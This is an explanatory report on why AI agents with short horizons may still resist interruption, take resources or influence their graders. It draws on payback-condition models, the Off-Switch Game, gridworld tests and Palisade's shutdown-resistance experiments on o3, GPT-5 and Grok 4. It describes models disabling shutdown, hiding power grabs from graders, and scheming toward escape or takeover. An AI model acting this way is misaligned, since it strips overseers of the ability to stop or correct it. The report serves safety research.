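# Instrumental incentives within short episodes: why an AI agent that cares only about its current task may still resist interruption, take resources or manipulate its overseers

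## Episodes, horizons and instrumental goals

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions and responding to their results. Safety researchers have long worried that a capable agent might try to gain power over its surroundings even though nobody gave it that aim, because power helps with almost any aim. A common reply is that an agent has little use for power if it cares only about its current task. This is partly right, because most ways of gaining power take a long time to become useful, but some help quickly. The standard example is a robot sent to fetch coffee.

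In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a robot whose only instruction is to bring coffee. Nobody has programmed it to value its own survival, but it can't bring coffee once it is switched off. Russell wrote that it therefore has a strong incentive to disable its off switch or even to kill anyone who might interfere. He later put the point on a slide as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (Russell, 2017). The errand takes only minutes, and the argument doesn't require the robot to care about anything that happens afterwards.

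In this report, an agent "cares" about an outcome if its choices depend on how they would affect that outcome, whether or not it feels anything.

### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, such as delivering coffee in the robot's case. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal, as when the robot disables its off switch. People have instrumental goals too. Most people file a tax return, though hardly anyone wants to, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of what they do want.

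The tax return example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it to explain why he avoided the word "drive", the term used by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions, because it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless explicitly counteracted.

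Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that achieving certain subgoals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

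Thorstad points out in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that Bostrom uses "therefore" to move from the claim that something would help an agent to the further claim that the agent is likely to pursue it. The second claim doesn't follow, because pursuing the thing may take more time or effort than it is worth. Most people would be better off speaking Mandarin, for example, but few take lessons. The inference is weaker still for an agent with little time, because whatever it pursues has to yield more than it uses up before the episode ends (the payback condition).

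Omohundro's chess robot has a stake in every game it might ever play, whereas the coffee robot has a single errand. In the 2008 talk that accompanied the paper, published as a transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the chess robot resists being turned off because, once off, "it plays no more games of chess". *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives it the goal of winning as many games as possible against good players. Several of Omohundro's arguments rely on this open-ended future. He argues that an efficiency improvement is worth making because it is made once and benefits the system for its lifetime, and that resources are worth taking early because the system can then use them for longer.

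A chess robot that wants only to win the current game has fewer of these drives. It still has a reason to resist being unplugged on move 20, because it would lose the game. It also has a reason to take more computing power, if that power arrives in time to deepen its search for the next move. But it has no reason to rob a bank to pay for chess tutors, one of Omohundro's examples, because the game will end before the first lesson. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), a later one-line version of the argument, applies whether the robot has this goal or a broader one, since it mentions only the goal of playing good chess and the fact that a machine plays none while it is off.

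Bostrom's argument for self-preservation also applies to agents with short-term goals. It assumes an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future" but does not say how far, so a few minutes is enough. He adds that even a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips could lead an agent to gather resources without limit, if it gave up nothing by doing so, because it could always use them to check again that there were 32. That goal has no deadline. A deadline would end the checking, but an agent that finishes early and has yet to be scored has the same incentive to gather resources and keep checking until the deadline arrives.

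### Three meanings of "short"

When people say that an agent works on short tasks, they may mean any of three quantities.

An agent's horizon is how far ahead outcomes matter to it. A short-horizon agent cares about nothing after the current episode or task. An episode is the stretch of activity whose outcome determines the agent's score. The safety argument depends on the agent's horizon.

Another is how long a skilled person would take to do the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this quantity to report a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. This measures capability, so a model could have a very long time horizon in METR's sense while caring about nothing past the next ten minutes.

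The last is clock time, the time that passes in the world while the agent runs.

Suppose a company asks an agent to rewrite its billing software, a job that would take a skilled engineer two working weeks. The agent finishes in three hours. The company's staff test the result the next morning and decide the score, and the agent cares about that score and nothing later. The task is two weeks long in human terms and three hours long by the clock, while the agent's horizon is about a day. Any of these figures could be called "short" or "long", and they support different conclusions. In three hours the agent can do two weeks' worth of an engineer's work, some of which could be work that nobody asked for, so someone who hears only "three hours" may underestimate what can happen in the run. The agent also has a stake in what the staff think of the software until they test it, which someone would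 miss by assuming that its interest ends with the run.

### What counts as an episode

The horizon is hard to observe directly, so people tend to infer it from training. The developers scored the agent at the end of each task, so presumably it learned to care only about the current task. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith found that this inference conflates two concepts. His report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, so he had to define the period that "later" follows.

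Carlsmith's *intuitive episode* is whatever natural-seeming unit engineers choose to call an episode and give reward at the end of, such as a game for a chess program or a conversation with one user for a chatbot. His *incentivized episode* is the span of time over which training actually pressures the model to optimise. Training penalises the model for ignoring consequences inside this span, but not for ignoring those beyond it. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, because no update to the model could have reflected anything its actions caused more than six months later. It may be far shorter. Carlsmith uses the word "episode" on its own only for the incentivized kind.

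The two often coincide, since engineers tend to reset the environment between tasks, which leaves one task no obvious way to affect the next. But Carlsmith gives several cases in which they may not. In one, the engineers call each day an episode, and each day an agent can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the agent that acts the next day. If training rewarded only the present day, the agent should learn to take the 1 unit. Krueger and colleagues ran tests of this kind on simple agents in 2020. Carlsmith reports that a basic method, which directly strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, did produce agents that took the unit. Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, sometimes produced agents that passed the reward on. In the results he reprints, three agents learned to keep the reward and two learned to pass it on almost 90% of the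 time, although the algorithm was designed to ignore reward from later episodes.

Selection on top of training can have a similar effect. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, after which the developers keep whichever does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice early games to improve its final one would have an edge. He calls this a toy case and suspects that such pressure is often much weaker than that of the main training algorithm. Ordinary language models are a more familiar example. They learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The usual architecture also rewards a model for computing things now that will help it predict later tokens, even though it would be natural to call each prediction an episode.

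So a developer who reports that an agent's episodes last an hour is describing how they chose to divide up training, which doesn't establish whether training pushed the agent to look more than an hour ahead. Carlsmith thinks people can settle that question only by examining the training process closely and running experiments, and he worries that his own terminology will give readers false comfort about it.

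An agent may also end up with goals that differ from the ones training encourages. If it is rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, it might learn to want coins in the next ten minutes. It might instead learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, and behave so similarly during training that the reward never distinguishes the two goals. Carlsmith compares this to human evolution, which never selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years later, though some people care about the far future anyway. Short episodes are therefore evidence that an agent has a short horizon, but they don't guarantee it. The argument that gaining power can be useful even within a short episode assumes that the agent's horizon is short.

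### Why some incentive remains

The argument has three steps.

1. A short horizon removes the agent's reason to seek power that pays off only after the episode ends.
2. Some power pays off before then. An agent gains at once by staying switched on until the task is done, by taking computing power or access that speeds the work, and by influencing the grader, which is whatever assigns the score: a person, a test suite or another model.
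3. So an agent that cares about nothing beyond the episode still has some incentive to seek power within it.

The first step is largely uncontroversial. Bostrom himself lists a very high discount rate, meaning a strong preference for near-term over distant outcomes, among the reasons even a superintelligent agent might not develop a technology.

Russell used a small model to support the claim that some kinds of power are useful quickly. He gave it in a public exchange with Yann LeCun and others, transcribed as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some probability *p*, however small, of switching the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. With a reward of 1 for the coffee and no other way to fail, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves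 the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero.

The mathematics is indisputable, and Russell treated it as settling the matter. But the model includes no penalty for pressing the button, and his opponents objected to that omission. Tony Zador, LeCun's co-author on the article that set off the exchange, answered that a robot that attacks people runs a considerable risk of retaliation, so attacking is unlikely to be its best plan unless it is all-powerful, in which case it has gentler options. The gentler option Zador mentioned, an impenetrable barrier around the off switch, did not reassure Russell, because a robot that nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

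LeCun's objections bear more directly on short horizons. Once the robot has brought the coffee, he wrote, its instinct for self-preservation disappears and "You can turn it off." He also held that instrumental goals steer behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, and that designers can write safeguards into the objective, much as carmakers include brakes. He is right about the robot after it delivers the coffee, and in this it differs from a robot whose goal is to win every future game of chess. But his remark leaves out the time before delivery, when someone may try to switch the robot off because it is about to knock over a child.

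The remaining disagreement is about how strong these incentives are. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, TurnTrout complained that nobody in the exchange realised they should have been arguing about how probable it is that seeking power is the best course, or that an agent learns to seek it, given its expected goals and environment. On the sceptical view, that probability is low for short tasks, and any gains are small, such as a bit more computing power or a few more minutes of running time. Carlsmith's position is in between. He thinks that training on shorter tasks may be a fairly simple way to reduce the risk of scheming (behaving well in training as a route to later power). But he also warns that a model that wants only reward on the current episode could fake good behaviour, or even attempt escape or takeover, to get it, especially if the episode is quite long.

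The sceptics can add that any remaining incentive should be easy to see. Unlike a schemer, which has a reason to pass every test and wait because it expects to benefit later, an agent that cares only about its current task gains nothing by waiting. If it is inclined to grab computing power, it will do so now, on an ordinary task, where developers can notice and train against it. This is probably the best argument for short horizons. However, it depends on somebody looking, and it is weaker when the agent's reward comes from a grader that would penalise the grab, because the agent then has a reason to hide it until it has been scored.

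## When a subgoal pays for itself before the episode ends

A toy model with invented numbers shows when trying to prevent an interruption meets the payback condition.

### The payback condition

Suppose an agent earns one point for every minute it works on a task that lasts *T* minutes. With probability *p*, someone will stop it halfway, and it will lose the remaining *T*/2 points. The agent can spend the first *d* minutes trying to prevent this, and the attempt works with probability *s*. It earns nothing during those minutes. With probability *q*, someone notices the attempt and deducts *K* points before the episode ends.

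An agent that ignores the risk expects *T* − *pT*/2 points. An agent that tries to prevent the interruption expects *T* − *d* − *p*(1 − *s*)*T*/2 − *qK*. The difference between the two is the net gain from trying:

net gain = *p·s·T*/2 − *d* − *q·K*

The first term is the agent's expected gain from its precautions, and the other two are its expected losses. The payback condition is that the three terms sum to more than zero. The agent has to finish its precautions before the interruption would come, so *d* must be less than *T*/2.

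Suppose *p* is 0.2, *s* is 0.9 and *d* is 2, with no penalty. On a 60-minute task the precaution saves 5.4 points on average and uses up 2, so the agent gains 3.4. On a 10-minute task it saves only 0.9 points and uses up 2, so the agent loses 1.1. The break-even length is about 22 minutes. A 10% chance of a 40-point penalty takes away another 4 points on average, which turns the gain on the 60-minute task into a loss of 0.6 and raises the break-even length to about 67 minutes.

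| Length of task | Expected points with no precaution | Gain from the precaution, no penalty | Gain with a 10% chance of losing 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9 | −1.1 | −5.1 |
| 30 minutes | 27 | 0.7 | −3.3 |
| 60 minutes | 54 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 hours | 108 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| 8 hours | 432 | 41.2 | 37.2 |

The precaution takes the same amount of time however long the task is, but the time it saves grows with the length of the task, so short tasks weaken the incentive to take it. An agent that could take the same precaution in a few seconds would save time overall even on a much shorter task.

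For Russell's coffee robot, *d* and *K* are both zero, so it gains by pressing its button whenever *p* is above zero. If the precaution instead takes two minutes and works nine times in ten, an agent with an hour-long task gains from it only when *p* is above about 7%.

The model assumes that the agent earns its points steadily, so a shorter task leaves it with less to lose. But many tasks give a reward only at the end, and then even a short episode can be worth protecting. If a cup of coffee is worth 10 points on delivery and nothing before, a robot with the same 20% risk expects to save 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 points by preventing the interruption, whether the trip takes five minutes or fifty. A two-minute delay reduces that gain very little unless the coffee gets cold. An agent whose code either passes or fails a set of tests is in much the same position.

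### Penalties that come too late

The penalty *K* counts only if it arrives before the episode ends. Suppose a security team finds the agent's interference a week after the score became final. The agent doesn't care what happens then, so *K* drops out of the sum and the gain on the 60-minute task goes back to 3.4. The developers may retrain the model in response, and later versions may behave better, but that prospect doesn't influence a short-horizon agent's decision.

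Developers can make the penalty count again by waiting to finalize the agent's score until they have checked the logs, so that whatever they find can lower the score. But the agent then has a stake in the check, and in everything else that could affect the score before it is final.

Even a penalty that arrives in time may be too small to deter the agent. If the worst a developer can do is cancel the score, an agent that takes the precaution on the 60-minute task risks about 57 points to gain 3.4. The threat therefore deters it only if the chance of detection is above about 6%.

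### Why any episode can contain an incentive

The payback condition determines whether a precaution is worthwhile. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a test for a simpler question, whether the agent has anything to gain from influencing a particular thing. It represents the situation as a diagram with one point for the agent's decision, one for the score, and others for whatever else matters. An arrow runs from one point to another wherever the first directly affects the second. The diagram allows an *instrumental control incentive* on something if the arrows lead from the decision to that thing and then on to the score.

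Their formal definition compares the score the agent expects when it acts as well as it can with the score it would expect if that one thing, and nothing else, changed to what it would have been under a different decision. If the two scores differ for every best way of acting, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on that thing. Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram test matches this definition. An incentive requires a path, and whenever a diagram has a path, some set of numbers that fits the diagram produces an incentive.

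*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates an earlier version of the test with a lecturer who wants students to do well in an exam and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't influence who falls ill and so has no incentive to control it. Older definitions would have counted illness too, because they considered only whether control would be useful. Carey and colleagues point out that, by those definitions, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so.

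The same test works for an agent with a task to finish. If the agent can affect whether someone interrupts it, and an interruption would reduce its score, then a path runs from its actions through the interruption to its score, and it may have an incentive to prevent the interruption. The test is the same for any episode length, and a short episode matters only because it leaves out some of the arrows. For example, the agent's actions might affect the company's profits next year, but those profits can't change a score that the company settles today.

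So the 10-minute agent in the table has an instrumental control incentive even though it loses by acting on it. If the precaution had the same effect on the interruption without using up any points, the agent would expect to score 0.9 points more. It leaves the interruption alone because the only way of preventing it uses up 2 points, but it would have reason to use a method that took less than 0.9. Clark (2026), in the single-author preprint *The Veto Variable*, instead says that an agent has an incentive only when some available action would gain it more than it loses. Where there is no such action, he calls the agent's position "a regret".

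The diagrams can't settle cases like this. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help compare the strength of different incentives, and that people have to know which things affect which before they can draw the diagram.

The test can still help designers remove an incentive. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and earns points for clicks. Its posts can change a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the system may gain by making people more emotional and easier to predict. The proposed remedy is to score the system on the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would make with their original opinions. Changing those opinions then no longer affects the score, as long as the predictions leave out the influence of earlier posts.

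### Whether a modest goal is enough

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that developers shouldn't rely on solving the problem by giving the agent a goal it can easily complete. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, Soares (2017) used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water.

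Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and it acts to maximize its expected score. It only has to fill one cauldron, but like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips, it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. It can always add another bucket in case of a leak, and then guard the cauldron in case someone tips it over. Each safeguard slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full, so the broom always has some reason to continue.

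Carlsmith, by contrast, considers an AI whose task is to make three to five paperclips before 5 pm, and says it can get over 99% of the value without seeking any power. The AI gains nothing by making a sixth paperclip or by planning past the deadline, so a factory would be of almost no use to it.

These examples are compatible, since a small gain in the probability of success is a reason to act only if it outweighs the downsides of acting. Soares's broom has nothing else to do once the cauldron is full, so any improvement is worth its time. If the paperclip AI is already 99.5% sure of success, further safeguards can add at most half a percent of the task's value, and even a 1% chance of losing the whole score would outweigh that. A small downside can therefore be enough to stop an agent from acting, but there has to be some downside.

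An agent that stops looking for improvements once its chance of success is good enough, rather than maximising that chance, has no reason to add safeguards to a full cauldron. However, this rule doesn't favour harmless plans over harmful ones. If ordinary work and an elaborate scheme to take over a factory are both likely enough to succeed, the agent could choose whichever it considers first.

Carlsmith's 99% also depends on how likely someone is to interfere. The hour-long agent in the table can expect only 90% of the available points without resisting interruption, because it has a one in five chance of losing half of them. An agent with a modest goal gains almost nothing from extra resources, but it can still lose points if it is interrupted.

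### Objections to the general thesis

Some philosophers think the instrumental convergence thesis is weaker than its advocates suggest. Their objections are about AI agents in general, and only some become stronger when the agent's horizon is short.

Short episodes strengthen the objection that getting something useful may not be worth the time or effort it takes. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of a superintelligent agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no need to improve its own mind, develop new technology or hoard resources, because all of these would delay the milk.

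The payback condition explains this, and it rules out more of these detours the less time an agent has. But Gallow's list of useless detours doesn't include survival, and a precaution that takes a few seconds would hardly delay getting the milk. So the example gives a good reason to think an agent on a short errand won't hoard resources, but a much weaker reason to think it won't resist an interruption.

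*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis. Tarsney treats an agent's power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities over outcomes, that it can bring about. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. Survival roughly fits this description, since an agent that stays on can usually do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it. Tarsney also shows that an agent will accept a small enough risk to reach a position that widens its range in every direction.

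He acknowledges that real choices rarely look like this, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. In one of his proofs, an agent chooses between two kinds of power, and which is greater depends on what the agent wants. With four possible outcomes, the agent can either rule out any one, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise any one to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers to rule it out, because that makes a good result certain. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers to raise its probability to 1/2, because ruling out another outcome would raise it only to 1/3.

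Short episodes create more of these trade-offs. An agent that spends two minutes of a ten-minute episode on a precaution can no longer get the full score for the task, so the safer position doesn't offer everything the riskier one did. Two minutes would hardly matter over a working day. Tarsney's reservation is therefore stronger for short episodes, except where the precaution takes almost no time.

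He thinks the thesis predicts most about agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome they choose. A short-horizon agent is unlikely to get such power over the world. But if it cares only about its score, controlling the grader would give it near-absolute power over the few outcomes that matter to it.

### Objections that count possible goals

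Other objections concern the assumption that an agent's goals are in effect drawn at random. Gallow makes this assumption to see how much follows from rationality alone. He finds that when an agent has two options, random desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. He therefore sees no reason to think such an agent is more likely than not to choose to survive or to gather resources.

With three or more options, he does find some mild biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, and in one of his illustrations the three options have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. It also tends to keep its present desires and to choose acts that give it more choices later. The last tendency should matter less in a short episode, where there is less time for later choices.

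The assumption of random goals doesn't fit an agent that developers have trained for a task. Gallow considers it a fair concern that such an agent is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary, but he sets the point aside. If the agent does want to finish its task, switching it off halfway would get in the way, and we don't need to average over possible desires to see this. Clark replies to Gallow along these lines, arguing that for any goal that requires the agent to keep running for a while, shutting it down too early reduces its success by definition. Clark concedes that this gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what the agent will do. The payback condition is an attempt to determine the size.

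The best-known theorem on power-seeking, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, also depends on counting possible goals. Thorstad (2026) explains it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay. Suppose that one move gives the agent a set of options that includes a copy, under different labels, of the options that a second move gives it. Then across all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the first move is best at least as often as the second. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so almost any other move gives it more options.

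This result holds for every value of γ from 0 up to but not including 1, so it covers agents that care very little about the future. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but only when γ is close to 1, so that the agent hardly discounts future rewards. If γ is 0.5, a reward ten steps away is worth about a thousandth of its full value. A short horizon therefore weakens their case about resources far more than their case about shutdown. The conjecture doesn't cover short-horizon agents, so it doesn't show that they will leave resources alone.

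Thorstad objects that shuffling rewards tells us little about any particular agent. In his example, an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it chooses to shut down. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of another state, we may get a different agent that avoids shutdown. In the working paper, Thorstad adds that the theorem assumes almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, although we want to know how agents will behave given the choices those people make.

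He also shows that the counting argument can produce absurd results. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. Dreamland has the most options, so by the same reasoning most agents should choose to go there. If that were right, people could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if agents would see that counting sheep forever is much like being off, then the number of states was never a good guide to what they want.

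These are serious problems for using the theorem to predict what unknown agents will do, but they matter less when the agent's task is known. For example, Dreamland would not help a coffee robot, because there is no coffee there.

### How far the agent would go

Thorstad's other main objection is that even if agents are likely to seek some power, they won't necessarily seek enough to disempower humanity. He would like more money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

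In the payback model, values like these count against a subgoal even when the agent expects to escape notice, so they are more dependable than a penalty for getting caught. As evidence that AI systems can have such values, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. But a chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what an agent will do when a shortcut is available. Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we have no more reason to expect an aversion to seeking power than an attraction to it.

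A short horizon limits how much an agent will give up for power. On the 60-minute task, even a precaution that always worked would save only 6 points on average, so the agent would never give up more than 6 expected points to take it. But this limit covers only the agent's own losses, which include harm to other people only if the agent cares about that harm or expects a penalty for it. An agent with very little to gain could still do a great deal of damage if it lost nothing by doing so. Whether it would go as far as taking control from people depends on how much it would have to give up and how likely it would be to succeed.

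## Resisting interruption during the task

Russell's coffee robot gains by disabling the human whenever there is any chance that the human will switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examines when a robot would leave its off switch alone.

### The Off-Switch Game

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and the robot wants whatever is best for the human. It has a plan that is worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be negative. The robot moves first. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either press the off switch or let it go ahead.

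| Robot's move | Value if the human would press the switch | Value if the human would let it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Announce the plan and wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot is certain that *U* is 10. Acting at once gives 10. Waiting gives 10 if the human lets it continue and 0 otherwise, so waiting is never better. If there is a 5% chance that the human presses the switch by mistake, waiting gives 9.5 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that when the robot is certain of its goal, waiting is a best move only if the human always decides correctly, and even then the robot gains nothing by it.

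The game is played once and nothing happens afterwards, so the robot's reason to bypass the human requires no long-term plan. It assumes that bypassing carries no penalty, as in Russell's coffee example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a penalty for disabling the switch as a possible extension.

Uncertainty about the goal can give the robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 2 on average. If the human knows which case is true, waiting for the human's decision is worth 6 on average, because the human will stop the plan if it is bad. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone because the human's decision depends on information the robot lacks.

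Even if the human decides wrongly one time in five, waiting is still worth 4. But the more confident the robot is in its plan, the fewer mistakes the human can make before waiting becomes the worse choice. A robot that is 90% sure its plan is good does better by acting at once if the human errs more than one time in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

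The argument also requires the robot to treat the human's decision as evidence about its goal. If it treats an interruption as a random event, waiting is never better than its best alternative. An agent whose code has to pass a fixed set of tests is in much the same position, because being stopped gives it no evidence about whether the code will pass. It would have a reason to allow the interruption if the person who can stop it also decided its score and would rate a bad result below an unfinished one.

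Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Designers therefore can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. The paper also points out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

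### An off switch in a gridworld

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested whether simple learning agents would disable an off switch. A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Here, the agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a goal, passing through a narrow corridor where an interruption cell has a 50% chance of holding it in place until the episode ends. A button disables the interruption, but reaching it requires a detour. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

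In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent that ignores the button and isn't interrupted reaches the goal in 8 steps and scores 42, while an agent that presses the button takes 12 steps and scores 38. An agent stuck in the corridor finishes with about −100, so ignoring the button gives an average of about −29. Pressing the button therefore lowers the score of an uninterrupted run by 4 points but raises the average score by 67. The detour would meet the payback condition even if the chance of interruption were only 3%.

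Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, in this environment for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions. A2C learns from the results of its own behaviour, including the episodes in which it got stuck, so it learned that the corridor was a bad route unless it pressed the button first.

Rainbow is based on Q-learning, whose estimates assume that the agent will choose the best available actions later on. When the interruption overrode the agent's move, Leike and colleagues had Rainbow learn from the forced move instead of the one it had chosen, so the interruption did not affect its estimate of the chosen move. This matched an earlier theoretical result by Orseau and Armstrong, but it required a slight change to their implementation of Rainbow.

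Both algorithms faced the same incentive, but only one learned to act on it, so an agent's behavior depends on how it learns as well as on the incentives in its environment. Rainbow's indifference to interruption offers limited reassurance about newer systems, since developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which Leike and colleagues list among the methods that don't ignore interruptions unless someone modifies them. Researchers still use the gridworlds, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the off-switch environment among its tests.

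### Language models and the shutdown warning

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, tested language models that could operate a computer. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, it received a warning that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. In the first experiments, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

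A later paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade covered 13 models. Thorstad (2026) summarises the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time without an instruction to allow it. Adding that instruction to the user's message reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task reduced its rate to 67%. Telling it that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction" reduced the rate to 2%.

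The results varied by developer. In the first round of tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when told to allow shutdown, and Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, even without that instruction. OpenAI's codex-mini resisted shutdown in 47% of runs even when told to allow it.

Palisade also moved the instruction from the user's message to the developer's message, which OpenAI trains its models to prioritize over the user's. OpenAI's models then resisted more often, and Palisade had no explanation.

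Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a similar test in which a language model controlled a robot dog and had to patrol a room with a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common in simulated trials but didn't eliminate it.

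### The reply from Google DeepMind

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models were confused about their instructions, since the user had asked them to solve all the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would make this impossible. The team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of instructions. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem and so triggered the shutdown.

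| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Runs in which it complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| To allow shutdown if a warning came | 84% |
| That shutdown took priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down after it had finished the maths | 100% |

The model often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which Palisade would not have counted as resistance, so the 7% figure doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The team also tested o3 and o4-mini with the last three sets of instructions, and both always complied.

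Gemini's written reasoning supported the team's suspicion. Whenever it failed to comply with the advance instruction to allow shutdown, it wrote that it had to complete its task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these failures, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions were the main cause and that the models were too sensitive to wording for this environment to provide much evidence of a drive to survive.

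Palisade had already responded to similar criticism by testing clearer instructions, and some models still resisted. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in their own environment, it was less effective than their own wording. The two groups largely agree on what happened but disagree about how much it matters that the right wording stops the behaviour. Ambiguity is a plausible explanation for the resistance of o3 and GPT-5, which nearly always complied after a simple instruction. It is less plausible for Grok 4, which resisted two times in three after being told to allow shutdown even at the expense of its task. A person who urgently needs to stop an agent also may not have time to find the right wording.

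### Why the models resist

The models' behaviour has three main explanations. A model may resist because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its current task. It may value survival for its own sake, perhaps because staying on was so often useful in training that it became a final goal. Or it may misunderstand what the user wants. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by changing the situation and seeing whether the model still resists.

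| Change to the situation | Model wants to finish the task | Model values survival for itself | Model misunderstands its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Complies | Resists | Complies |
| The user cancels the task and then shuts the model down | Complies | Resists | Complies |
| The model learns that the shutdown is permanent | No change | Resists more | No change |
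| The user clearly puts shutdown first, but the score still depends on finishing | Resists | Resists | Complies |

The DeepMind results are evidence against a strong drive to survive, since all three models complied once the maths was done and when they expected to be wiped. Palisade found more resistance in every model it tested after adding a warning that the model would never run again, but cautioned that this prompt was unrealistic and that the models had probably recognised it as fiction. A weak preference for survival remains possible, but a clear instruction was enough to override any that existed in the DeepMind tests.

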